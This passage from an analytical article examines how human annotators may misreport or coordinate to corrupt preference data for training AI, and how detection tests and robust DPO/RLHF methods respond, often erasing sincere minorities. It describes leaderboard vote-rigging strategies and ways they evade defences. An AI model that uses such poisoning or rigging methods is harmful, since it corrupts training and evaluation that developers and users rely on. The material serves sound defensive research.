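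If a dataset doesn't record annotators' groups, Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping them by behaviour, though they have not tested this with NUTMEG. This would put a coordinated bloc in one group because its members give matching labels. Demographic groups don't depend on the labels people give, but people can lie about their background. If 20 coordinated accounts claim to belong to a group with 15 real members, they can outvote the real members and determine the group's estimated truth. The real members would then look like spammers.

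Even accurate group labels don't capture disagreement within a group. If an annotator shares a group's age, gender and education but not its view of a disputed pair, NUTMEG treats their label as an error, just as MACE treats dissenting labels from a minority group. Adding smaller groups can help, but each group then has fewer labels.

### Treating some workers as adversaries

Some crowdsourcing methods are designed to account for deliberate manipulation. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) divides workers into honest ones, who may make mistakes but follow a common probabilistic model, and adversaries, who can follow any other strategy. Its algorithms give each worker a penalty based on conflicts with other workers and flag those with the highest penalties as suspects.

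The "soft" version assigns one penalty point to each side of a disputed item and splits it equally among the workers on that side. If four choose A and one chooses B, the four receive a quarter of a point each and the dissenter receives a full point. A worker's final penalty is their average over all the disputed items they labelled. Workers who agree with more people get lower penalties, so a large bloc can defeat this method. If three honest workers and four adversaries label every item and the adversaries always give the wrong answer, each honest worker gets a penalty of 1/3 and each adversary gets 1/4.

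The "hard" version is more resistant to colluding adversaries. For each disputed item, it gives one worker on each side a full penalty point, choosing the workers to spread the points as evenly as possible. Adversaries who attack many items can no longer keep their penalties low just by agreeing with each other, because someone on their side must take a point for every disputed item. The method penalises all workers who label many disputed items, including honest workers.

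Jagabathula and colleagues tested the approach on five real datasets. Removing up to 10 workers improved the accuracy of six standard methods for combining labels by 9.8% on average. This is useful evidence for tasks with known answers, because the researchers could check the labels against those answers.

Their theory also shows that $k$ adversaries can choose labels that make them look exactly like $k$ honest workers, even if honest workers never make mistakes. No method can then use the labels to tell the two groups apart better than by guessing, so the algorithms need a majority of honest workers. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) can in principle handle a majority of adversaries, but it assumes that honest workers follow the Dawid-Skene model and that adversaries haven't seen the honest workers' labels.

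Jagabathula and colleagues define the true label for a subjective task as the majority opinion of the population. This is the most troublesome assumption for preference data, because an annotator who sincerely and consistently holds a minority view then gives wrong labels in a regular pattern, which is what the algorithms are designed to detect in an adversary.

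## Testing whether labels follow the annotator's interests

A strategic annotator can produce the same labels as an honest person with different values, so a developer has to consider what the annotator stands to gain. Strategic labels should favor the annotator's interests more strongly when the annotator has more influence on the trained system, and not at all when the annotator has none. Careless labels should show no such pattern, because accidental errors don't depend on who benefits from them.

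Sincere values are harder to rule out, since people often believe in what benefits them. A landlord who prefers chatbot answers that favour landlords may be protecting an income or expressing a conviction, and the labels would favour landlords either way. A correlation between interests and labels therefore isn't enough to show strategic misreporting. The developer needs the annotator's stake, or the influence of the labels, to vary for reasons unrelated to the annotator's views, ideally at random.

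### A test from peer grading

In peer grading on a curve, every student is known to gain when their own work moves up the ranking. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) designed a test for this setting in *Catch Me if I Can*. Each reviewer ranks a few works by other people, and a publicly known rule combines the rankings into a final order. An honest reviewer ignores their own work when ranking the others, whereas a strategic reviewer might push down close rivals. The null hypothesis is that no reviewer's ranking depends on which work is theirs, and the alternative is that at least one reviewer's ranking does.

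The test statistic adds up how much the reviewers' rankings helped their own work:

$$\tau = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in A(i)} \Big(\Lambda_j(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[\Lambda_j(\tilde\pi, \pi_{-i})\big]\Big)$$

$A(i)$ is the set of works by reviewer $i$, and $\Lambda_j$ is the final position of work $j$, where 1 is the best. $\pi_i$ is the reviewer's ranking, $\pi_{-i}$ is the other reviewers' rankings, and $\tilde\pi$ is a random ranking of the works that reviewer $i$ received. A negative difference means that the reviewer's own work finished in a better position than it would have under a random ranking.

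Suppose a reviewer ranks works X, Y and Z, giving them 3, 2 and 1 points in order of rank. The reviewer's own work has 10 points, and other reviewers have given X and Y 8 each and Z 3. Works with equal points share the better position. If the reviewer honestly ranks X first, X finishes with 11 points and the reviewer's own work comes second. If the reviewer puts Z first, neither X nor Y can get more than 10 points, so the reviewer's own work comes first. A random ranking puts Z first a third of the time, which gives the reviewer's own work an expected position of 1.67. The honest ranking therefore adds 0.33 to the total, and the strategic ranking subtracts 0.67.

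One such total proves little, because an honest ranking can also happen to help its author. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore keep the rankings fixed, shuffle which reviewer wrote which work, and recalculate the total, skipping any shuffle in which someone would have reviewed their own work. If everyone was honest, the real total should be similar to the shuffled ones. With 100 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the test flags possible manipulation when no more than five shuffled totals are at least as low as the real one.

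Stelmakh and colleagues prove that this procedure raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever rule combines the rankings. The proof doesn't require a theory of how people cheat. It does assume that works are assigned to reviewers at random, apart from conflicts of interest, and that the errors and personal tastes in an honest ranking are unrelated to the reviewer's own work.

Preference data would often violate the assumption about tastes. Even in peer grading, a student who writes briefly may sincerely prefer brief essays, and their ranking then depends on their own work without any dishonesty. The researchers simulated a different violation, in which students who produce better work also grade more accurately, and false alarms stayed within the 5% limit. That result is reassuring for courses where strong students grade more carefully, but it doesn't cover students who prefer work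 like their own.

### A game in which 55 students cheated

To see how people manipulate rankings, the researchers recruited 55 attendees of a graduate course on AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Each played one of 20 contestants with values from 1 to 20, saw the values of four others and ranked them. The researchers instructed them to manipulate their ranking to improve their own position. In the first four rounds, their opponents were bots that ranked honestly. In the fifth, they played against each other. All but two participants tried to manipulate their ranking in every round, and those two did so in four of the five.

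In the first round, half of the participants whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the honest order, which brings no gain on average. By the fourth, 96% ranked opponents by how far their values were from the participant's own, with the most distant first. A participant with a value of 10, for example, would rank opponents with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2 in the order 2, 16, 7, 12. This order gives the fewest points to the closest opponents and the most to those who are too far ahead to catch or too far behind to be a threat.

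The researchers then ran the test 1,000 times per round, each time drawing 20 of the 55 participants to fill the 20 positions. In one version of the test, they judged each ranking against what the other participants had submitted. In the other, they replaced those submissions with impartial rankings, in this case the true order.

| Share of runs in which the test raised an alarm | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
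|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With impartial rankings | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Without impartial rankings | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The difference was clearest in round 4, when almost all the participants whose strategy the researchers could classify had chosen one that works against honest opponents. With impartial rankings, the test checked whether each ranking would have helped the participant who gave it if the others had been honest, and it always detected the manipulation. Without impartial rankings, it checked whether the ranking helped among 19 other manipulators, and often it didn't. Because the test counts only successful manipulation, its detection rate was 1%, below the 5% that random alarms would achieve.

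In round 5, both versions of the test failed. Most participants still used the distance strategy, and 16% of those whose strategies were classified had switched to one designed to beat it. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the failure to an unlucky assignment of who ranked whom. All 1,000 runs for a round used the same assignment, and some assignments leave most players unable to improve their position. When the researchers simulated 1,000 new assignments with artificial players using the round 5 strategies, the version with impartial rankings detected manipulation more often than chance. The 1.00 in round 4 also comes from a single assignment, so it is no more typical than the 0.09.

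The test can detect cheating in a group but can't identify who cheated, which Stelmakh and colleagues consider an advantage because it avoids personal accusations. A bigger obstacle for preference data is that the test depends on impartial rankings. The contestants had a true order, and the test still worked when the researchers added a lot of noise to it. When annotators disagree about values, labels from outsiders with no stake only show what those outsiders prefer.

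### Strategic people who report truthfully

The students were told to manipulate. In ordinary life, strategic people may have little reason to misreport, as Kawai and Watanabe (2013) found for Japanese general elections in *Inferring Strategic Voting*. They estimate that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, meaning that they considered how their vote could change the result. The rest were sincere voters, who always choose their favourite candidate. They also estimate that only 1.4% to 4.2% of the strategic voters voted for someone other than their favourite, which the paper calls misaligned voting.

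A vote changes the result only if two candidates are tied, or if one is a single vote behind the other. In the model, the expected benefit of voting for candidate $k$ is

$$\bar u_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{l} T_{kl}\,(u_k - u_l)$$

where $u_k$ is how much the voter values having $k$ in office and $T_{kl}$ is the relative chance that $k$ and $l$ will be in such a close race. Suppose a voter values the liberal at 1, the centrist at 0.6 and the conservative at 0. If a close race between the centrist and the conservative has a relative chance of 0.9 and each of the other two pairings has 0.05, a vote for the centrist is worth 0.26 and a vote for the liberal only 0.035. The voter abandons their favourite. If the liberal and the conservative are the likely front-runners instead, a vote for the liberal is worth 0.46 and a vote for the centrist almost nothing. The same strategic voter then votes exactly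 as a sincere one would.

Kawai and Watanabe report ranges for the share of strategic voters because the votes only partially identify it. Several values fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not necessarily narrow them down to one. A vote for the centrist shows only that the voter doesn't like the centrist least. Researchers also can't observe what voters believed about the race.

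The researchers get around part of this by comparing municipalities. Voters in the same electoral district have the same candidates and are assumed to have the same beliefs about who might win, so differences between municipalities in that district help show how voters' characteristics relate to their preferences. The researchers then compare similar municipalities in different districts. Suppose the liberal candidate gets 60% of the vote in a liberal municipality within a liberal district, but only 45% in a similar municipality within a conservative district, where the other 15 points go to the centrist. A quarter of the liberal's supporters have apparently switched. If every strategic supporter would switch in that situation, a quarter of the supporters are strategic. If half of the strategic supporters dislike the centrist too much to switch, then half of all the supporters are strategic.

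The percentages depend on the version of the paper. Kawai and Watanabe's 2010 draft, *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that 75.3% to 80.3% of voters were strategic and that misaligned votes made up 2.4% to 5.5% of all votes, or 3.0% to 7.3% of strategic voters' votes. Its abstract gave the 2.4% to 5.5% as a share of strategic voters, so the published abstract may also be imprecise about which group its smaller range refers to. Misaligned votes are rare on either reading, but many races were close. According to the draft, if everyone had voted sincerely, one party would have won 17 to 40 more of the 175 seats in the data and another would have won 20 to 45 fewer.

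An annotator who is willing to lie may still find that honest labels serve their interests on most pairs. A developer who finds few false labels can therefore conclude that few annotators had a reason to lie on the pairs tested, but not that few annotators are strategic. Some who labeled honestly might start to lie if the developer changed the aggregation rule or the mix of prompts.

### Apparent strategy where there is none

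Estimates like these assume that people in similar places would vote alike if they were all sincere. But liberals in a conservative district may be more moderate, in which case the missing 15 points reflect their values.

Eggers, Li and Rubenson (2026), in *Strategic voting or confounding?*, found evidence of such a problem in related research that uses surveys to test whether voters abandon parties that are doing badly. Surprisingly, voters in these studies seemed to desert small parties about as much under proportional representation, where a vote for a small party is less likely to be wasted, as in elections where only the first-placed candidate wins. Eggers and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a larger dataset and then ran placebo tests. These tests check the assumptions behind a research design, for example by applying the same analysis to an outcome that the supposed cause should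 not affect (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*).

The outcome here was party identification, meaning which party people feel they belong to. People have no strategic reason to stop identifying with a party because it is likely to lose, yet the usual analysis found apparent strategic behaviour there too. This is plausibly because whatever makes a party unpopular in general also makes it less attractive to the respondent. A more rigorous design reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and Eggers and colleagues suggest that isolating the effect of a party's popularity may be fundamentally harder than researchers had recognised.

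This is a strong warning against inferring strategy from existing preference data, though it does not refute Kawai and Watanabe, who used municipal vote counts and a different method. Suppose teachers show a stronger preference than other annotators for answers that defend teachers' pay. A developer could run a placebo test by checking whether teachers also show this preference in a private survey whose answers are not used for training. If they do, conviction explains the labels at least as well as strategy does.

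### Randomising whether the labels count

A developer can avoid much of this confounding by randomly choosing which labels will influence the system. Nobody appears to have tried the design proposed below on preference data.

The developer divides each annotator's comparisons into batches and randomly assigns each batch to be used in training or discarded. The developer tells annotators before each batch whether its labels will be used, and has to do as announced, because annotators who suspect that every label counts have no reason to behave differently. The developer then compares how often each annotator chose the answer that serves their suspected interest in the two conditions. The annotator's values, background and reading of the instructions are the same in both, so none of these can explain a systematic difference.

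Effort can also explain a difference in labels between the batches, because people may read more carefully when their labels matter. The batches therefore also need pairs on which the annotator has nothing to gain, such as two explanations of how to boil an egg. Effort should affect the labels on these pairs but strategy should not, so they work like a placebo outcome.

| Annotator | Pairs with a stake, when labels count | Pairs without a stake, when labels count |
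|---|---|---|
| Honest, with common or unusual values | No change | No change |
| Equally careless in both conditions | No change | No change |
| More careful when labels count | More consistent choices | More consistent choices |
| Strategic only when labels count | Shift towards own interest | No change |
| Strategic in both conditions | No change | No change |
| Saboteur only when labels count | More bad answers | More bad answers |

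An annotator might also take extra care only on subjects that matter to them, which would look like strategy in this table. Pairs on which the annotator's honest view conflicts with their interest can help distinguish the two. Suppose an annotator would honestly choose answer A 73% of the time but would benefit if the system learned to give answer B. Extra care should raise the share of A, perhaps to 82%, whereas strategy should lower it. The developer can look for such pairs in the batches that don't count.

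The fifth row shows the design's main weakness. A strategist neither gains nor loses by lying in a batch that doesn't count. The test relies on people telling the truth when lying is pointless, either because they prefer honesty or because keeping up a false position takes effort. Someone who knows about the test can use the same false values throughout and look like a sincere dissenter. The test can therefore provide evidence that an annotator is strategic, but passing it is poor evidence of honesty.

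### What happens when people know they are training an AI

The closest published experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told only some participants that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments (each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*), participants who knew about the training changed their decisions to teach the AI to make fair offers. They did so whether or not they could benefit from the trained AI themselves.

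These experiments show that telling people their choices will train an AI can change those choices. But the people training the AI were not necessarily misreporting anything. Someone may accept a stingy offer for the money and still believe that an AI should not make one. An annotator may enjoy a cruel joke but not want a chatbot to tell it. If annotators think about their own enjoyment in one condition and about good policy in the other, their labels will shift without deceit. The developer should therefore ask the same explicit question in both conditions, such as which answer the system ought to give.

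When the participants later played again and learned that their responses would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as habit. In the proposed design, a batch that counts can therefore affect a later one that doesn't. A strategist who keeps misreporting out of habit will show too small a difference between the batches, and the test may miss them. Randomising the order of the batches lets the developer check for this. Comparing annotators whose first batch counted with those whose first batch didn't avoids carry-over, but it only shows whether the group shifts and can't identify individual strategists.

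Annotators also have to read and understand what they are told. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most also skipped the information about how it would work. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness. Even so, a line of small print above a batch is not enough, because many annotators may skip it. The developer could make annotators answer a question about the condition before each batch, and let them try again if they get it wrong. Excluding those who fail instead would undo the randomisation if more of them fail in one condition.

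### How many comparisons the test needs

If an annotator chooses the answer that serves their interest with probability $p_1$ when labels don't count and $p_2$ when they do, the approximate number of comparisons needed in each condition is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. An annotator who exaggerates a score gap of 1 to a gap of 3 picks the higher-scored response 95% of the time instead of 73%, and detecting this takes about 39 comparisons per condition. If they exaggerate only to a gap of 1.5, the rate rises from 73% to 82%, and detecting it takes about 360 comparisons per condition. The developer then has to collect about 720 comparisons in total and discard half of them.

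Allowing for effort takes more comparisons, because the developer has to estimate four rates instead of two to show that the shift is greater on pairs with a stake than on pairs without one. If the annotator stays at 73% on the pairs without a stake, detecting the larger shift takes about 100 comparisons of each kind per condition, and detecting the smaller one takes about 775. Testing individuals is therefore realistic for blatant exaggeration by people who label many pairs, but not for subtle exaggeration or for someone who labels only 50 pairs.

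Pooling annotators gives more data but dilutes the effect if only a few of them exaggerate. With 100 annotators and 40 comparisons each per condition, the developer has 4,000 comparisons per condition and can detect an average shift of just under 3 percentage points. If five of the 100 annotators exaggerate from 73% to 95% and the others are honest, the average moves by only 1.1 points, and detecting that would take about 25,000 comparisons per condition. The developer also has to count each choice as for or against that annotator's own interest, because otherwise the exaggerations of a landlord and a tenant will cancel out.

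### Testing many annotators at once

At a 5% significance level, a developer who tests 1,000 honest annotators should expect to flag about 50 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%. Flagging an annotator then requires a result that chance would produce only once in 20,000 tests. Keeping the 80% chance of detection takes roughly 120 comparisons per condition for the larger shift and 1,100 for the smaller. The milder Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It needs less data, but the developer has to accept that some flagged annotators will be honest.

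The problem grows when developers test each annotator for several possible interests. An annotator might have a stake in answers about their employer, religion, country and union. Testing 1,000 annotators for all four means 4,000 tests. If developers look at the labels first and then work out which interest they might serve, the true number of tests is unknown and no correction will be reliable. Developers should write down the suspected interests and the pairs they concern before annotation starts.

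A high share of suspicious groups means little until the developer compares it with the share that chance would produce. *Does widespread collusion undermine the case for using peer-assessment schemes with assessed group work?* (2025) examined how first-year economics students graded the other members of their project groups. It found possible collusion in only 4 to 7% of student pairs, but 35 to 55% of the groups contained at least one such pair. A group of five has ten pairs. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of being falsely flagged, about 40% of groups would contain a flagged pair even if nobody had colluded.

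### Votes on public model rankings

Public leaderboards offer the most direct evidence on detecting people with a stake in the outcome of pairwise comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. Companies gain publicity and revenue from a high rank, which gives them a motive to manipulate the votes. The studies below simulated attacks on real voting data, so they measure how well defences might work, not how much manipulation takes place.

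In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested a simple manipulation strategy on more than 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. The attacker works out which models wrote the answers, then votes for the target model whenever it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two. Adding up to 10,000 such votes raised models by as many as 15 places, and gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000. Votes on pairs without the target help it by lowering its competitors' standing. A check limited to votes on the target would therefore miss part of the manipulation, as it would in the Borda example, where there are false labels about C and D.

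*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a test for suspicious voters. The test multiplies together the probabilities that an ordinary user would cast each of a voter's votes, then compares the product with those of simulated ordinary voters. It flags the voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters look at least as unusual. In simulations by the researchers, who worked with the Chatbot Arena developers, the test could identify an attacker who always voted for the target model and chose at random between other models, but an attacker who followed the public ranking on the other pairs easily escaped detection.

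The researchers then considered publishing a slightly wrong ranking so that they could detect attackers who copied it. Adding more noise to the ranking made attackers easier to detect but made the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

A test like this measures how unusual a voter's choices are, not whether the voter has a stake in the result. Suppose ordinary users choose a certain model over its rivals 40% of the time, and one voter who likes its terse style chooses it in 16 of 20 votes. The chance of an ordinary user choosing it at least 16 times in 20 is about 0.03%, so the test flags this voter even though all their votes were honest.

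*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested three defences. The simplest one suspended users who cast the same vote many times in a row. Even with a threshold of 100 identical votes, it removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who abstained whenever the target model was absent. A likelihood test caught a more sophisticated strategy that also used votes on other models. But when about 20% of the attacker's votes were normal, detection accuracy fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

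The third defence deleted votes that contradicted past win rates, regardless of who cast them. At its strictest setting, it discarded any vote for a model whose expected chance of winning was below 30%. The best attacks still raised the target by six or seven places. The filter would also delete many honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter removes every vote from the 25% of people who prefer the other. Of the defences tested, this one most clearly erases a minority view while leaving much of the manipulation in place.

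Fleisig and colleagues propose looking for voters whose votes consistently help one model, which comes closer to testing for interest than looking for unusual voting in general. Such voters are difficult to detect when attackers spread their votes over several accounts or cast only some of them strategically. The method also requires records of who voted. The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) don't identify voters, and one person may have cast several votes, so outside researchers with such data can't run these checks.

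### Accounts that act together

Attackers who spread their votes over many accounts keep each one inconspicuous, but they still have to change the overall result. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, therefore start with the result and look at the accounts afterwards. For each item and period, such as a product's reviews in one week, they compare the distribution of ratings with a reference distribution. They subtract the difference that chance alone would produce in a sample of that size, which leaves a score $d_t$ that averages zero when nothing is wrong. Only then do they look at who took part. An account's score is

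$$S_u = \sum_t a_{u,t}\, d_t$$

where $a_{u,t}$ is the number of ratings that account $u$ gave in period $t$. Suppose two accounts each gave one rating in ten periods, with $d_t$ at 0.3 in distorted periods and -0.02 in the others. An account that took part in three distorted periods scores 0.76, and one that took part in a single distorted period scores 0.12. Being active doesn't raise the score by itself, because positive and negative values cancel out over time.

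Guo and colleagues inserted artificial groups of manipulators into real Amazon review histories. They measured success by the chance that their new score ranks a random manipulating account above a random comparison account, where 0.5 equals guessing. As they assigned the same manipulated reviews to fewer accounts, so that each account appeared more often, this chance rose from 0.500 to 0.797. In a test that mixed different kinds of coordination, a measure of how often accounts acted together reached 0.750 alone and 0.874 when combined with the new score. The method can't catch accounts that attackers use once and abandon. They also say that evidence of a distorted result does not by itself establish coordination, intent or responsibility.

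This caution matters even more for preference data, because sincere communities can produce the same pattern. Suppose a vendor recruits 30 annotators from a religious community and gives them many prompts about family life. The share of votes for certain answers moves away from the reference, and the same 30 accounts appear in every affected batch. Their labels agree with each other and differ from everyone else's, and they may have joined in the same week and worked at the same hours. All of this would also fit a coordinated campaign, and the method would give all 30 high scores.

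Pairs of answers on which their shared values give no guidance are more informative. If two answers are equally good, people from the same community should choose independently, apart from habits such as always clicking on the left. The developer can stop that habit from producing matches by randomising the order of the answers separately for each annotator. Over 30 such pairs, two independent people should make the same choice about 15 times, and the chance that they do so at least 28 times is less than one in a million. A match that close suggests that one person or one program controls both accounts. The threshold needs to be this strict because 1,000 accounts form almost 500,000 pairs, and a much looser one would flag large numbers of strangers. The check misses people who coordinate only on the subject they care about.

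Randomising whether labels count could help distinguish a coordinated campaign from a community that sincerely shares a view. If the whole group labels a batch that it knows won't count, sincere members of a community should agree with each other as much as before, while members of a campaign who follow instructions only when it matters should agree less. Pooling the group's labels makes this drop in agreement much easier to detect than a shift in one person's labels, though a disciplined campaign could avoid it by following the same instructions in every batch.

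## Training a reward model when some labels may be corrupted

A developer can try to limit the damage from false labels without knowing which ones are false. Robust training methods aim to produce roughly the same reward model or policy whether or not some labels are wrong. Each method assumes something about how labels go wrong, and labels from an honest minority can fit that assumption as well as labels from careless or hostile annotators do.

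### Correcting for a known flip rate

Many of these methods modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely it is under the policy than under a fixed reference model, and adjusts the policy to widen the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

If $g$ is the gap in favour of the chosen answer, DPO minimises the average of $\ell(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$, as a Bradley-Terry fit does. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assumed that each label has the same known chance $\varepsilon$ of flipping, whatever the pair, and that this chance is below 50%. Their loss is

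$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(g) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The subtracted term cancels the average effect of flipped labels, so the expected loss on noisy labels equals the loss on clean ones. For policies with a simple mathematical form and data that cover the relevant features well, the distance from the best policy is guaranteed to be at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. Matching the guarantee for clean data therefore takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, or 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

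Now suppose that nobody makes any errors. On a certain pair, 80% of annotators sincerely prefer answer A and 20% sincerely prefer answer B. An ordinary fit learns that A wins 80% of the time. The correction assumes that the observed share $q$ is a mixture of unflipped and flipped labels from a true share $p$:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

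| Assumed flip rate | Calculation | Learned share for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 / 1.00 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 5% | 0.75 / 0.90 | 83.3% | 1.61 |
| 10% | 0.70 / 0.80 | 87.5% | 1.95 |
| 20% | 0.60 / 0.60 | 100% | Grows without limit |

If the assumed flip rate is 20% and 20% of votes favour B, the policy trains on the same loss as if every vote had favoured A. The B votes add 0.2 × 0.8 to the weight on the loss that favours B, and the correction to the A votes subtracts 0.8 × 0.2, leaving a weight of zero. The correction also erases any other minority whose share is no larger than the assumed flip rate.

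The correction works when the assumed flip rate is right. If 10% of labels really had flipped, A would have won 74% of the comparisons, and the formula would restore the true 80%. But we can't infer the rate from the labels on this pair. An observed 80% share for A is consistent with an 80 to 20 split and no flips, an 87.5 to 12.5 split with 10% flips, or a unanimous preference for A with 20% flips. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data. If those data also reflect the majority's taste, the best-performing rate may be one that erases the minority's preference.

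Using published error rates as the flip rate is risky. *PORT* (2026), which proposes another robust variant of DPO, cites evidence that 20% to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets contain errors. A developer who chose a flip rate from that range would treat a minority of up to 20%, or even 40%, of the labels on a given pair as errors. Some of these reported errors may be sincere disagreements about matters such as length.

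Conservative DPO, an older method, adds the flipped loss instead of subtracting it. In the 80/20 example, it learns a 74% preference for the majority's choice at an assumed flip rate of 10%, and 68% at 20%. The result still reflects the minority's preference but overstates the minority's size.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Real errors are unlikely to be equally common on every pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each comparison. Their method, FA-DPO (Flipping-Aware DPO), minimises the average of

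$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(g) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-g)\big]$$

A logistic model predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two answers, how probable their wording is under the policy, and their scores. Training alternates between this model and the policy. When $\varepsilon_x$ exceeds 50%, the label counts as evidence for the answer the annotator rejected.

Xu and colleagues prove that with the correct flip probabilities, the loss has the same minimum as on clean data. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already predicts the clean preferences correctly. Each result assumes that the other part of the method is already correct, so together they don't guarantee that training both parts from scratch will recover the clean preferences and the flip probabilities.

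On the 80/20 pair, an estimated flip probability of 20% again leads to 100% for A. Length makes this mistake more likely. If most annotators prefer detailed answers and a minority prefers brevity, the minority will disagree with the majority mainly on pairs with a large difference in length, and the flip model can treat those disagreements as labeling mistakes. This is sometimes right, because long answers tire people. But the model's inputs don't include who made each label, so it can't use whether the same people disagree every time to tell the two cases apart.

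### A small number of outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels are sound and a few are arbitrarily wrong, perhaps on purpose. Their method, R³M, gives each label its own adjustment $\delta_i$ and minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma(g_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

A positive adjustment makes a surprising label less surprising without changing the reward model. The second term is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which charges for the size of each adjustment and keeps most of them at exactly zero. For a given reward model, the best adjustment is

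$$\delta_i = \max\big\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - g_i,\; 0\big\}$$

This limits how strongly any label can pull on the score gap. In an ordinary fit, a label's pull is $1-\sigma(g_i)$, which approaches 1 when the label strongly contradicts the model. Under R³M, the pull never exceeds $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the 80/20 example settles where $0.8(1-p) = 0.2 \times 0.5$, so the model learns an 87.5% probability that A is preferred. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it learns 95%. In both cases, the method gives a positive adjustment to every B vote and to no A vote, so it marks the entire minority as outliers.

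The guarantee bounds the squared error in the rewards by a multiple of

$$\frac{\text{number of outliers}}{n} + \frac{\text{number of rewards to estimate}}{n}$$

The bound shrinks to zero only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of labels. If outliers grew with the square root of the number of labels, there would be 100 among 10,000 labels and 1,000 among a million, so their share would fall from 1% to 0.1%. A minority that makes up 20% of annotators would contribute 2,000 of the 10,000 labels and 200,000 of the million. Its share stays the same, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The theorem doesn't justify treating such a group as outliers, but the algorithm adjusts its labels anyway. The guarantee also doesn't apply to saboteurs who make up a fixed share, even 2%.

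The theorem gives little evidence that the adjustments help. Its proof sets the penalty so high that any adjustment would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the loss, so all the adjustments stay at zero and the estimator reduces to the ordinary fit. The theorem therefore shows that sufficiently rare outliers stop mattering as data accumulate, even without R³M.

### An arbitrary share of corrupted data

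The broadest assumption lets an attacker inspect the dataset and change up to a share $\varepsilon$ of its entries in any way, including the answers themselves. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the current version of a paper that first circulated in 2024, use it to cover both attacks and noise. It would also cover strategic misreporting, whatever the annotator's motive. Their reward model maximises a trimmed likelihood:

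$$\max_{\theta}\;\max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\;\sum_{n \in S} \log P_\theta(o_n)$$

Here $o_n$ is a label, $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\theta$ contains the reward model's parameters, and $S$ is the set of labels the algorithm keeps. The algorithm fits the reward model, drops the share $\varepsilon$ of labels that the model fits worst, refits it to the rest, and repeats this until the improvement is very small. A separate robust learning algorithm then trains the policy.

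The upper bound on the gap between the policy and the best one depends on how well the data cover the situations that matter. With uniform coverage, the bound is almost proportional to $\varepsilon$, the share of the data that is corrupted. Under one weaker coverage condition, it grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so cutting corruption from 4% to 1% only halves it. More data doesn't remove this gap, because the attacker corrupts the same share of the new data.

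Trimming affects the 80/20 pair much as the flip correction does. If the algorithm drops 10 of 100 labels, all 10 are B votes, and A's share rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%. If it drops 20, no B votes remain. The guarantee assumes that a single reward function produced all the uncorrupted labels. When two groups have different values, no such function exists, and the easiest way to fit the data is to treat one group's labels as corrupted.

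### Losses that give extreme labels vanishing weight

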